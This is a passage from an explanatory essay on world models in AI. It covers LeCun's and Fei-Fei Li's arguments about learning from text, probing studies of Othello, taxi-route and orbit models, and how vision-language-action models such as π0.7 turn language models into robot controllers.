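| Synthetic-data engine or executable planner | Invented recordings of pushes, for training a policy or converting into actions | DreamGen, RoboMaster |

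The categories overlap, and the last one describes a use more than a kind of model. Sora is a future-video predictor. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, which generates a scene frame by frame as a user moves through it, is an interactive simulator. Only the first two categories more or less meet the strict definition of a world model by design. An interactive simulator accepts actions, but it meets that definition only to the extent that it shows their true effects. It might instead show the cup sliding smoothly to a stop no matter how fast it was pushed.

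*A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), from Fei-Fei Li's company World Labs, calls the term one of the "most overloaded" in AI and divides world models by what they output. Renderers output images for people to look at, simulators output the state of the world (such as the shapes and positions of objects), and planners output actions. The essay argues that simulators matter most. World Labs, which announced in September 2026 that it was joining the chipmaker AMD, sells a simulator, so it has a commercial interest in this view.

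World Labs' simulator, Marble, generates a three-dimensional scene from a prompt, including surfaces that a conventional physics engine can use to compute collisions. (World Labs' *Research & Insights* lists a newer model, Atlas, released on 12 November 2026.) Marble is an awkward case for the strict definition because it could supply the table and the cup, but the physics engine would work out how far the cup slides, and would need a value for the friction.

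### A world model is not a policy

A world model takes an action as part of its input and outputs a prediction, while a policy outputs an action. For the sliding cup, a policy would return "1.0 m/s" given an observation of the table, and a world model would return "about 17 cm" given that speed. Using the world model to move the cup also requires a goal and a procedure for choosing among actions.

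Keeping the two separate helps when the goal changes. If someone wants the cup to stop after 10 cm, the planner can reuse the same model and pick 0.8 m/s, with a predicted distance of 11 cm. A policy that has learned only the 17 cm push would need new training. However, planning is slower, because the model has to make a prediction for every candidate, while the policy makes one calculation. Developers can avoid this delay by training a policy inside the world model beforehand, as the Dreamer systems do, and then running the policy by itself.

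The taxonomies differ on whether vision-language-action models are world models. World Labs includes them because it counts them as planners, which it treats as a type of world model. Wang and colleagues class them mainly as policies and exclude any that react directly to camera input without an identifiable prediction. I think Wang and colleagues are right, because a definition that covers every function from observations to actions would also cover a thermostat.

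A policy can still capture some physics. A robot that reliably pushes cups to the right place on many different tables must be responding to something related to friction. But nobody can use the policy to predict what would happen if the robot pushed harder. World-action models fall between policies and world models. They adapt a pretrained video or world model to output actions, and many also predict the future. Wang and colleagues include such a system when its predictions influence what the robot does.

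### Pixels or a latent state?

A world model also needs a format for its predictions. The most obvious choice is to predict the next camera images pixel by pixel. Any video can then serve as training data, since the next frame is the right answer, and a person can watch the predicted video to see, for example, whether a cup falls.

Most pixels are irrelevant to the decision. In a 256-by-256-pixel image, a cup 30 pixels wide and 30 high covers about 1.4% of the picture. If the model predicts that the cup stays on the table when it really falls, fewer than 3% of the pixels are wrong. But a slight change in the lighting, which doesn't matter to the decision, can alter every pixel. Training that penalizes all pixel errors equally therefore tends to use much of the model's capacity to predict shadows and wood grain.

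The alternative is to predict a latent state, a compressed internal description of the scene. An encoder turns each image into a list of numbers, and the model predicts how those numbers will change after an action. For the cup, three numbers would do: its position, its speed and the friction. This greatly reduces the computation needed to try out many actions. Craik had already noticed that a model doesn't have to look like the thing it models. His example was Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys and levers that correctly calculates the height of the water.

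Latent models differ in how they learn which information to keep. Dreamer learns its latent state partly by reconstructing images from it, while V-JEPA 2 predicts features of the video rather than the frames themselves. DeepMind's MuZero goes further and predicts only the quantities used for planning, such as rewards and the value of a position. According to Zidan and colleagues, it reached superhuman performance in several domains without being given the rules. This is good evidence that planning doesn't require realistic images, although board games don't involve the hidden physical properties, such as friction, that robots have to deal with.

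If a model is trained only to predict the next latent state, and not images, its encoder can produce the same numbers for every image, which makes the predictions always correct but useless. Researchers call this collapse, and LeWorldModel prevents it with an extra term in the training objective that controls how the latent states are distributed. An encoder can also fail less obviously by discarding a detail that turns out to matter, such as the thin film of water on the table.

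Some models predict in physical units instead. PointWorld, which Wang and colleagues describe, predicts how far each visible point in a scene will move in three dimensions after a robot's commands. Errors in such models are distances, which are easy to compare with the 3 cm between the cup's target and the edge of the table. Nobody can tell from a purely latent model's predicted numbers that the cup is about to fall.

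## How much about the physical world can be learned from text?

Yann LeCun argues that text is too scarce, and carries too little data, for a machine to learn from it how the world works. His best-known argument compares a language model with a small child. *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models* quotes him saying that a big language model trains on roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, which would take a person 400,000 years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun puts the capacity of the optic nerve at about one megabyte per second. Multiplying these gives

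16,000 hours × 3,600 s/hour × 1,000,000 bytes/s ≈ 5.8 × 10¹³ bytes,

which he rounds up to 10¹⁴. On these figures, the child has seen about as much data in four years as the model gets from all that text. LeCun concludes that "we're never going to get to human-level intelligence by just training on text".

Another version makes the child's lead much larger. Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, reproduces a calculation in which each eye has a million nerve fibres and each fibre carries 10 bytes per second. The child then receives

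16,000 × 3,600 × 2 × 1,000,000 × 10 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes,

compared with 10¹³ bytes of text for the model. LeCun called this 50 times more data, although his rounded totals give a ratio of about 100.

### Counting bytes

The two versions differ so much because nobody is sure how much information the optic nerve carries. Estimates range from about 1 to 10 megabits per second, or 7 trillion to 72 trillion bytes over 16,000 hours. Even the highest estimate is less than the 100 trillion bytes of text in the first version.

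The number of bytes a person takes in is a poor measure of how much they learn. At a megabyte per second, a child who stares at a closed dishwasher for an hour takes in 3.6 billion bytes, nearly all of which repeat what she saw in the first second. The sentence "Cups go upside down on the top rack" takes up 35 bytes and summarizes what someone learned from loading many cups. When people write about the world, they leave out most of the data they took in by looking at it.

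LeCun replies that redundancy is what self-supervised learning needs. Self-supervised learning trains a model to predict some parts of the data from others, as in next-token prediction. He is right that a model can't learn anything from data in which no part helps to predict another, such as random static, even though static contains a lot of information in the technical sense. This shows that video can be good training data, but not that the number of bytes is a good measure of how much there is to learn, because the thousandth hour of video from the same living room adds much less than the first.

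People who are blind from birth receive none of the visual data in LeCun's calculation, yet they still learn that cups fall and that doors swing on hinges. So understanding the physical world can't require a large amount of visual input. But unlike language models, blind children can pick cups up, drop them and hear them break. Touch and hearing supply far less data than sight, but much of it comes from the child's own actions, which makes it easier to distinguish what an action causes from what usually happens alongside it. The example therefore weakens LeCun's argument about the quantity of data more than his conclusion that text alone isn't enough.

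According to Brown University (2026), LeCun wants AI systems to learn from images, video, audio and scientific data, which he says the developers of language models tend to ignore. That criticism is less accurate now that the leading models aren't limited to text.

### What LeCun and Li think is missing

LeCun also argues that the training method behind language models works badly outside language, one of three limitations he lists in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026). A model can assign a probability to every possible next word, because there are only so many words, but nobody knows how to do this usefully for every possible next frame of a video. If a camera pans across a room, the earlier frames don't determine what will come into view. A model that has to predict every pixel produces a blurry average, as The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*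 explains. LeCun would rather predict an abstract representation of the scene, which he calls joint-embedding prediction. He admits that he expected self-supervised learning to succeed with video and was surprised that it worked so well for text.

LeCun also says that language models lack a world model in the strict sense, so they can't plan by searching for actions that lead to a goal. He makes an exception for systems that generate many candidate answers and use a second network to pick the best, but says these are no longer pure language models. This exception makes his claim easier to defend but less important, since companies can add search to their models.

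Finally, LeCun notes that developers rely on experts to write answers for additional training. The experts can't cover every question, and he says models produce nonsense on the ones they miss. That claim is hard to reconcile with the fact that models now solve research-level mathematics problems nobody had answered for them. LeCun acknowledges that a computer can check proofs and programs automatically. His objection is stronger for physical tasks, where checking an answer may require trying it on a real cup.

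Fei-Fei Li, who created the ImageNet image dataset, makes a related argument in her November 2025 essay *From Words to Worlds*, where she calls language models "wordsmiths in the dark". Animals sensed and moved long before any of them spoke, and children spend months or years learning through play before they can talk. Li concludes that the rest of thought is built on spatial intelligence, the ability to understand and act in physical space. Her argument has the same weakness as Brooks's, because the fact that evolution may have produced perception first doesn't show that a machine needs it first.

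Li gives examples of discoveries that she thinks text alone could not capture. Eratosthenes worked out the size of the Earth after finding that the sun's rays fell at an angle of 7 degrees in Alexandria when the sun cast no shadow in Syene. He may have needed spatial intelligence to make this discovery, but a reader can follow his reasoning from a written description: 7 degrees is about 1/51 of a circle, so the Earth's circumference is about 51 times the distance between the two cities. Watson and Crick's discovery of the structure of DNA is a better example for Li, because they made it by moving metal plates around.

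Multimodal models, which take images as well as text, typically convert their input into one- or two-dimensional sequences of tokens. Li says this makes simple spatial tasks, such as counting the different chairs in a short video, unnecessarily difficult. She also wrote that the best multimodal models rarely beat chance at estimating distance, orientation and size, and could not navigate mazes or predict basic physics.

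In July 2026 World Labs announced that it was buying SceniX, which Columbia University professor Yunzhu Li co-founded. *Fei-Fei Li on Spatial Intelligence and Robotics* (Li, Li and Casado, 2026) discusses why training robots may require a fundamentally different approach from training language models.

### A board inside a list of moves

LeCun's and Li's arguments would be weaker if a model trained only on sequences of symbols could infer what produced those sequences. Researchers first tested this on small models with very simple worlds.

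In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT-style model on 20 million random games of Othello, in which two players place black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board and flip any opposing discs they trap. The model received each game only as a list of the squares where the players put their discs, without the board or the rules. After training, its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorization can't explain this, because another model still had an error rate of only 0.02% when its training data left out every game that started with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

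To find out whether the model kept track of the board, researchers trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts whether each square is black, white or empty. Its input is the model's activations, the numbers the model computes on the way to its output. The probe was wrong on 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for a probe trained on an untrained network. A probe may pick up information that the model doesn't use, so the researchers also edited the activations until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square. The model's predictions then changed to fit the altered board.

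Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that the model's internal board was simpler than it had looked. A linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the activations, had failed to find black and white discs, but it worked once they labelled the discs "mine" and "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Llama and Qwen, and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy.

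Othello is an easy case because the list of moves contains everything needed to reconstruct the board. Ordinary text leaves out a lot, but models trained on it can still learn something like a map. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) fed almost 40,000 place names into Llama-2, a now very old language model, and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from its activations. They measured accuracy with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. Probes on the largest version of the model scored 0.911 for places around the world but only 0.359 for places within New York City. Similar probes could estimate when historical figures died and when books and films came out.

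The probes may have learned some of the geography themselves. If the model only stored which country each city was in, a probe could learn where the countries are and put every city in the middle of the right one. Gurnee and Tegmark checked for this by training the probe with one country left out at a time. Its average error on the missing country rose from 0.071 to 0.164, on a scale where random guessing scores 0.5. That is still much better than chance, so Llama-2 probably did represent location, though less neatly than the headline figure suggests. As Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge, such a map is not a causal world model, because it doesn't predict what will happen.

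### Good directions, bad map

A model can also make legal moves without tracking the board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect-4 that has seven columns and 1,000 rows and is played until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

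The main experiment used taxi trips in Manhattan. Researchers turned routes into lists of compass directions and trained GPT-2-style models to predict the next turn from the origin, the destination and the turns so far. One model learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes on maps with slightly altered street lengths, and a third from random walks. All three predicted legal turns nearly 100% of the time. The model that learned from shortest routes found a true shortest route for 97% of new trips.

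They then tested whether the models had a consistent map. If two routes lead to the same intersection and the taxi has the same destination, the same continuations should be possible after both routes. The models often accepted a continuation after one route and rejected it after the other.

| Training routes | Legal next turns | Consistency score (a true map scores 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest | nearly 100% | 0.10 |
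| Shortest, with altered street lengths | nearly 100% | 0.05 |
| Random walks | nearly 100% | 0.50 |

When Vafa and colleagues drew the street map that best fitted the third model's routes, the map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. They also tested the second model with detours, replacing some of its turns with the legal turn it had ranked lowest. Replacing 1% of turns cut the share of valid routes from 96% to 64%, and replacing 10% cut it to 4%. They found similar inconsistency in large language models of the time. GPT-4 solved every seating puzzle they gave it but scored only 0.21 for consistency.

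Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, later examined the activations of the model trained on random walks and found an accurate map. They could read the taxi's position from the activations with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. When they edited the activations to move the taxi to a different intersection near its destination, the model picked the correct next turn from there in 93% of 200 test cases, compared with 8% for random edits.

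The model's problem was that it sometimes lost track of its position. It stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns of activation, and on long, unusual routes the pattern for the true position can become too weak to stand out from the others. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened that pattern, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. So a model can have a good map and still give bad directions, and testing only its behaviour won't reveal whether the map or the position tracking failed.

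The two models trained on shortest routes still did badly, with only 12.7% and 17.1% of intersections meeting the 90% standard. Beckmann and colleagues think the type of training data matters most. Random walks go down streets that efficient drivers avoid. The same pattern appears in Othello, where a model trained on random games passed Vafa and colleagues' tests and one trained on championship games did badly. The random datasets were also much larger, so quantity may explain part of the difference.

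If the type of data is the main reason, text has a gap that more text may not fill. People write for a purpose, and they rarely describe actions that nobody would sensibly take. Robot demonstrations have the same gap. In the sliding cup example, the robot needed to know about a fast push on a damp table, but nobody had recorded one.

### Orbits without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a model that predicts orbits also learns the law behind them. They trained one on the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems, and its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it to output the gravitational force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

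F = Gm₁m₂/r²,

where G is a constant, m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, and r is the distance between them. Finally, they searched for the formula that best described the model's answers. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, all wrong. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), in which distance plays no part. The same search did find Newton's law when they applied it to a comparison model that had received the true masses, positions and velocities.

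The way the model received the positions may explain part of this failure. Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a separate token, so at the start of training the model had no information about which bins were next to each other. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) used continuous coordinates instead and added noise to the training inputs to keep small errors from building up.

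What their model learned then depended on how many earlier positions it was given. With 100, its activations encoded the shape of the elliptical orbit almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998), matching Kepler's description of orbits, which came before Newton's explanation. With only the last two, they encoded the gravitational force (R² of about 0.999). Two positions are enough to work out where a planet is and how fast it is moving, and Newton's law requires nothing else about its past. By limiting the model to two positions, Liu and colleagues had therefore built a little physics into the design. The model with the longer history also predicted orbits more accurately, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would have chosen the model that encoded ellipses rather than the one that encoded gravity.

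None of the taxi or orbit models was trained on English text. A language model doesn't have to discover the law of gravity from orbits, because thousands of textbooks print the formula. These experiments are therefore better evidence about models that learn from raw recordings, such as video or robot data, than about whether a model can use a law that is already written down. A model trained on recordings may predict accurately without having found the underlying law.

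Li's claim that multimodal models judge distance and size at close to chance level may already be out of date. Fable 5.2's RoboDojo score would be hard to achieve without locating objects reasonably well, unless the software that turns the model's text into arm movements handles most of the spatial reasoning. But the score doesn't show how far the model is from human ability, which would require testing people on the same tasks with the same images and controls. They might do worse than expected, since most people are also bad at judging distances in a photograph.

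### Knowing about cups and moving them

To slide the cup from the earlier example, a language model can use information found in books. It can produce the formula for the stopping distance, calculate the launch speed if it is given the friction, and predict that a damp table will be more slippery.

Text doesn't contain the friction of a particular table on a particular day, so a robot sliding a cup across it has to look for damp patches or try a gentle push first. Even with the right friction, the model can provide only the speed the cup needs, not the motor commands that would produce it. Those commands depend on the weight of the arm, the wear in its joints and how much water is in the cup. Someone who has read every book on juggling will still drop the balls for much the same reason. This fits Anthropic's robot experiments, in which language models did better as supervisors than when they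 controlled the joints directly.

Tokens can represent motor commands as well as words, so the obstacle is data rather than symbols. People have recorded far less motor data than text, and a log from one robot arm only partly applies to another.

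## How is a language model turned into a robot controller?

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) partly make up for the shortage of motor data because they learn from images and text before they are trained on any robot recordings. Physical Intelligence announced one such model, π0.7, in April 2026, and *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes it in detail.

### From camera images to an action chunk

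Suppose π0.7 is controlling a two-armed robot that has to put a cup in the dishwasher. The model receives camera views from the front, from each wrist and sometimes from behind. Each view can include six frames taken a second apart, which gives the model a short memory. It also receives the angles of the robot's joints and the written instruction.

A vision encoder converts the images into lists of numbers that the rest of the model can process like words. The joint angles go through a simpler conversion. Everything then passes through the backbone, a pretrained vision-language model that has to connect the word "cup" to the right part of the picture. The backbone of π0.7 started out as Gemma 3, an open Google model with 4 billion parameters.

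A smaller network of 860 million parameters, called the action expert, computes the movements. It takes the backbone's activations as input and outputs an action chunk of 50 steps. Most of the company's robots take 50 steps per second, so a chunk lasts one second. The robot carries out only the first 15 or 25 steps before switching to a new chunk based on newer images.

Keeping the action expert small makes the model faster. On one Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip, π0.7 computes a chunk in 38 milliseconds in its simplest configuration and 127 milliseconds at worst.

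### Tokens and flow matching

Early VLAs, such as Google DeepMind's RT-2 from 2023, output movements in the same way as words (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, *VLM4VLA*, 2026). OpenVLA, a later open model, also works this way. It splits the range of each movement into intervals and gives each interval a token (*Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations*, 2026). If a wrist can turn through 180 degrees and the software uses 256 intervals, each token covers about 0.7 degrees. The model then learns to predict the next action token with the same loss that it used for text.

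Generating robot commands as tokens is simple but can be slow, because the model outputs tokens one after another. A robot with two six-joint arms and two grippers needs 14 numbers per step, so a 50-step chunk would take 700 tokens without compression. Physical Intelligence's *π0* (2024) added continuous outputs to a vision-language model because dexterous work can require up to 50 commands per second.

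The obvious way to output continuous numbers is to train a network to minimize its squared error on the recordings. But this can go badly wrong when there are two good ways to do something. Suppose a bottle stands between the gripper and the cup. In half the recordings the operator reached around it on the left, which we can call −1, and in the other half on the right, which we can call +1. If the network outputs a, its average squared error is

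½(a − 1)² + ½(a + 1)² = a² + 1,

which is smallest at a = 0. The arm goes straight into the bottle, although nobody ever demonstrated that.

A policy that uses tokens avoids this problem, because it can give "left" and "right" a probability of 50% each and then pick one. Flow matching, the method that π0 and π0.7 use, does the same for continuous movements by gradually turning random noise into an action chunk. In training, the software takes a recorded chunk A and random noise ε of the same size, and mixes them:

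M = τA + (1 − τ)ε.

Here τ runs from 0, where the mixture is pure noise, to 1, where it is the recorded chunk. The network v receives the mixture M and the value of τ, along with the observation o and the instruction ℓ, and has to predict the direction from the noise to the recording. Lin, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training*, give the loss, which in this notation is

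L = ‖v(o, ℓ, M, τ) − (A − ε)‖².

To produce a new chunk, the policy starts from fresh noise and follows the predicted direction in a few steps (five for π0.7).

The loss is still a squared error, so the network still averages, but only over recordings that could have produced the mixture it is given, weighted by how likely they are. Both routes around the bottle are equally likely at first, but soon the mixture moves to one side and the other route becomes very unlikely. With a perfectly trained network, noise from a standard normal distribution and a starting value of 0.5, five equal steps take the value to 0.40, 0.33, 0.34, 0.60 and 1.00. It first drifts towards the bottle and then moves away to the right. Starting from −0.5 gives the same values with negative signs, so the random starting value determines which way the arm goes.

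Averaging may be less of a problem than this example suggests. Zhang and colleagues built VLAs with a plain regression output, trained on a loss close to squared error, and found them competitive with a flow-matching design on simulated benchmarks. They chose regression over flow matching because flow matching's randomness would have required many more trials for a fair comparison. Regression may work well on these benchmarks because the demonstrations mostly agree, or because the current image usually shows which way the arm is already going.

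π0.7 also uses tokens, but only in training. Its backbone learns to predict the recorded actions as compressed tokens, while the action expert learns by flow matching. The training procedure stops the action expert's errors from changing the backbone, because token prediction is more stable. It isn't clear how much the tokens themselves contribute. Lin and colleagues, who work mainly at the Toyota Research Institute, found no statistically significant benefit from adding action tokens to the training of their own VLAs, although their action network was connected to the backbone differently.

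### A planner above the policy

An instruction such as "clean the kitchen" involves dozens of smaller jobs, and a robot doesn't need to choose the next job many times a second. Google DeepMind therefore uses two models, as Parada describes. Gemini Robotics ER 2, a vision-language model, observes the room, plans the steps and tracks progress. Gemini Robotics 2, a vision-language-action model (VLA), moves the robot.

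For the cup, ER 2 might tell the VLA to open the dishwasher, watch the video until the door is down and then tell it to pick up the cup. Developers set up the VLA as a tool that ER 2 can call, just as it can call Google Search. ER 2 can work out the next step while the robot is still moving. In Google's tests, ER 2 did better than its predecessor, ER 1.6, with a VLA on a real robot, with a VLA in simulation and with a person operating the robot remotely. The test with a human operator shows how good the planning is when clumsy movements are less of a problem.

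The planner also has to detect when a step is finished. If it wrongly registers the dishwasher as open, the robot will move the cup into a closed door. Google tested ER 2 on sorting video frames into five levels of progress, and it was right 57.4% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. It did better at finding the moment when a particular event happened, with an accuracy of 91.3%.

Splitting the work gives a robot access to nearly everything a language model knows about chores. But the model has to convey that knowledge in a short instruction such as "Open the fridge door," which doesn't specify how to hold the handle.

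One model can also both choose the next step and produce the movements for it. π0.5, which Physical Intelligence released in 2025, first writes itself a short instruction, such as "pick up the pillow", and then outputs an action chunk. But when Lin and colleagues had their policies write a chain of thought before each action, performance on their simulated tasks didn't improve. Some of this text described what the arm would do over the next second or two, which is probably less useful than a plan for a long chore.

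### Learning from failed attempts

Earlier Physical Intelligence models received only a short description of the task. The training prompts for π0.7 can also include the current subtask, the length of the whole recording, a quality score from 1 to 5 and a label for whether the robot made a mistake in that part of the recording. For a recording of a robot peeling vegetables, the prompt might give the subtask "pick up the peeler", a length of 8,000 steps, a quality score of 5 and a label of no mistake. People assign the quality scores and mark the mistakes.

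These labels matter because a policy trained by imitation copies bad behaviour as well as good. If the gripper misses the cup in 30% of the recordings, a policy π(a | o, ℓ) that imitates them perfectly will also miss about 30% of the time. Adding a quality label q changes the policy to π(a | o, ℓ, q), which can learn clumsy movements for q = 1 and careful ones for q = 5. When the robot is in use, the software always sets the labels to quality 5 and no mistakes. It also sets the speed label to a speed that only about 15% of the recordings for that task reached.

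The failed attempts are useful because they show the robot in situations that good demonstrations rarely include, such as just after the cup has slipped. Ai and colleagues think this makes the policy more robust. Using them also lets the company train on recordings from tests of its earlier models. Some of these recordings come from π*0.6, which had improved through its own practice, so π0.7 could learn those skills by imitation. On the laundry, espresso and box-folding tasks that π*0.6 had practised, π0.7 roughly matched the specialized versions without task-specific fine-tuning, and it completed more laundry and boxes per hour.

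Ai and colleagues tested the labels by training eight models to fold T-shirts and shorts. They ranked the recordings by speed and quality of folding, then trained on the best 30%, the best 50%, the best 80% or all of them, with and without labels. The models trained with labels kept improving as recordings were added, even though the average quality of the recordings fell. Adding the worse recordings could make the models trained without labels worse.

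A separate experiment with the full model gave similar results. Leaving out either the labels or the recordings from earlier tests reduced performance on every task tested, especially successes per hour.

These results support the idea that more data makes robots better, but π0.7 also needs people to watch recordings and grade them, a condition that didn't apply to text. Grading still takes much less work than collecting only perfect demonstrations.

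The prompt can also include subgoal images, which show how the scene should look a few seconds later, for instance with the gripper closed around the cup. These images convey details that are hard to put into words. They also simplify the policy's task, because it only has to find the movement that leads from the current image to the subgoal.

A separate 14-billion-parameter image generator produces the subgoals. Physical Intelligence calls it a world model, but it is one only in the broad sense, because it predicts the result of an instruction rather than of a particular action. It takes 1.25 seconds to make a set of images on four H100s, and the arms keep moving while it does. The software requests new images every four seconds, or sooner if the subtask changes. The generator first learned from images on the web, so it is another way web data can influence what the arms do.

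### Shirts and sweet potatoes

In the most carefully designed test of π0.7, the model folded shirts with a pair of UR5e arms, although Physical Intelligence had no recordings of those arms folding laundry. The company had recordings of the UR5e arms doing other tasks, and many recordings of people folding laundry with a small two-armed robot. The UR5e arms are larger, heavier and harder to control precisely. The small robot's operators often tilted the gripper to press the cloth against the table, but on the UR5e π0.7 picked the cloth up from directly above, which suits the larger arms better.

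The company asked ten of its most experienced operators to do the same job by remote control, to find out how hard it was. They averaged 375 hours of practice on various robots, but none had folded a shirt with the UR5e. Each had three attempts and no warm-up, with the same time limit, starting position and scoring as the policy.

| | Success rate | Average task progress |
|---|---|---|
| Human operators | 80.6% | 90.9% |
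| π0.7 with subgoal images | 80% | 85.6% |

The Robot Olympics lacked this kind of comparison. Experts failed about as often as the policy, which suggests that many of the policy's failures came from a robot that is difficult to use.

Thirty human attempts are too few to show whether the policy or the operators did better. If the operators succeeded in about 24 of them, their true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 63% to 90%. (The reported 80.6% isn't a whole number of successes out of 30, so there is a small discrepancy somewhere.) Ai and colleagues don't say how many attempts the policy made. The operators would presumably also have improved with a day of practice. So the policy performed about as well as skilled people who were new to folding shirts with this robot, which is still impressive, but not necessarily as well as people who had practiced the task.

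Another test was to load a sweet potato into an air fryer. When π0.7 received only that instruction, it made a few false starts and did only part of the job, according to Physical Intelligence's announcement, *π0.7* (2026). It did much better when a person coached it with instructions such as "pick up the sweet potato" and "open the air fryer". Earlier models did very badly even with coaching, because they couldn't follow the instructions well enough.

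The company then used the coaching instructions to train a planner, a copy of the model that outputs subtasks instead of movements. With this planner, the robot could load the air fryer by itself about as well as it had with a human coach, without anyone recording new arm movements. π0.7 therefore already had most of the physical skills and mainly lacked the ability to put them in the right order. That is encouraging, because language models are good at ordering the steps of a chore. But the planner had been trained on this chore, so the result shows that teaching a robot can take little effort, not that the robot can work out a new chore alone.

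π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks from its training data. On new tasks, or familiar tasks with a new robot, Ai and colleagues report success rates of 60% to 80%.

They also tested what kind of data helps with new tasks. One version of the model trained without the 20% of robot data that had the greatest variety of tasks, and another trained without a random 20%. The first version did much worse than the second on short tasks that the company hadn't collected recordings for. Varied data seemed to help the taxi-route models similarly.

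### How new were the new tasks?

The air fryer may have been less new to π0.7 than it sounds. Physical Intelligence searched the training data for anything similar and found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, plus some from DROID, an open dataset recorded with a different type of arm. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports that in the DROID video the arm opens an air fryer drawer and puts a bottle inside. π0.7's task was nearly the same, with a sweet potato instead of a bottle.

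Ai and colleagues accept that it is hard to tell which tasks are truly unseen in such a large dataset. The company says the recordings look quite different from what its robot did. The paper also argues that recombining familiar pieces is the essence of compositional generalization, and that a behaviour is equally useful in practice whether it is completely new or a new combination of old parts.

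I think they are right about the practical benefit for someone who only wants a sweet potato cooked, but the difference matters for predicting what the robot can do next. If it needs a close match for every appliance, someone will have to record every appliance, whereas a few hundred basic skills might cover most of a kitchen if it can combine "open a drawer" with "put an object inside". The company could find out by removing all the air fryer recordings, training the model again and repeating the test, though this would be expensive. Its experiment with varied data doesn't answer the question, because it removed a fifth of the robot data at once rather than the closest matches.

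The tests that required π0.7 to do the opposite of what it had seen are more convincing. In the training data, robots moved food from the fridge to the microwave, and the company hadn't collected any recordings of the reverse. A policy that copied the closest match in that data would tend to move the food in the wrong direction. π0.7 could follow the reversed instruction, but the subgoal images were critical to its success. It could also put dishes in the trash and trash in the dish bin when asked, which earlier models struggled to do. Opening a microwave and picking up a plate were familiar movements, so these tests are evidence that π0.7 can recombine skills it already has, but not that it can invent new ones.

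Physical Intelligence's customers still mostly supply recordings of their own tasks. In October 2026 the company opened a service, described in *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), that lets them upload data, fine-tune a model and run it on their robots. Supplying recordings makes sense if a factory needs a higher success rate than the 60% to 80% that π0.7 achieves on new tasks.

### What carries over from images and text?

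Starting from a pretrained backbone helps only if the model retains some useful knowledge as it learns to control a robot. Early results favored pretraining. On five tasks, π0 had an average score of 0.88, where 1 means complete success, compared with 0.31 for a model that hadn't learned from web data. But π0 was also more than six times as large, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of pretraining from the effect of size.

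Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) reports a cleaner experiment, in which the company trained versions of the model with different parts of the data missing and tested them on familiar objects and on kinds of object that weren't in the robot data. The web portion of the training data consisted of captions, questions about images and examples of locating objects.

| Data left out | Success with familiar objects | Success with unfamiliar objects | Correct object or action chosen, unfamiliar objects |
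|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 94% | 94% |
| Web data | 82% | 74% | 80% |
| Data from other types of robot | 67% | 49% | 67% |
| Data from stationary robots in many places | 57% | 31% | 33% |

The unfamiliar objects were tested in an easier task (moving a named object into a drawer), so the numbers are comparable only within each column. Web data made almost no difference for familiar objects but raised success with unfamiliar ones by 20 percentage points. Most of this gain came from better understanding of the instruction, since without web data the robot more often reached for the wrong object. A model trained on thousands of captioned pictures of colanders can find a colander even if none appeared in its robot training data.

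Data from other robots mattered more than web data in every column, which fits the results of the Robot Olympics. A robot seems to learn how to reach for an object from robot data, with web data helping it decide which object to reach for.

However, the experiment probably understates the value of pretraining. The version "without web data" still started from a backbone pretrained on web data, and the company left out only the web examples it normally mixes with the robot data later. The 20 points therefore measure the added benefit of continuing to train on web data after pretraining.

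Lin and colleagues studied this practice, called co-training, on a larger scale. They trained 89 policies and tested them in 58,000 simulated rollouts and 2,835 real ones. Adding image-and-text data or data from other types of robot helped policies handle unfamiliar conditions, perform new tasks and follow instructions. Combining the useful sources helped more. Policies trained only on robot data became worse at answering ordinary questions about images, but co-training restored much of this ability.

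Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026) reached a compatible conclusion in *Rethinking VLM Representation for VLA Initialization*. They found that the original pretrained model was a key source of a VLA's performance. Before turning the model into a policy, they gave it extra training on questions about physical scenes. Training a small set of added parameters worked more reliably than changing all of the model's parameters, which suggests that heavy retraining can damage what made the original model useful.

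Zhang and colleagues tested whether more capable vision-language models make better robot controllers by turning 24 of them into VLAs in the same way and comparing them in three simulators. Starting from a pretrained model consistently beat starting from random parameters, a comparison the π0.5 experiment lacked. But a model's general ability poorly predicted how well it controlled a robot. Kosmos-2, an older and generally weaker model, beat Qwen2.5-VL in some of the environments. Extra training on skills that sound useful for robots, such as estimating depth or pointing at objects, didn't reliably help either.

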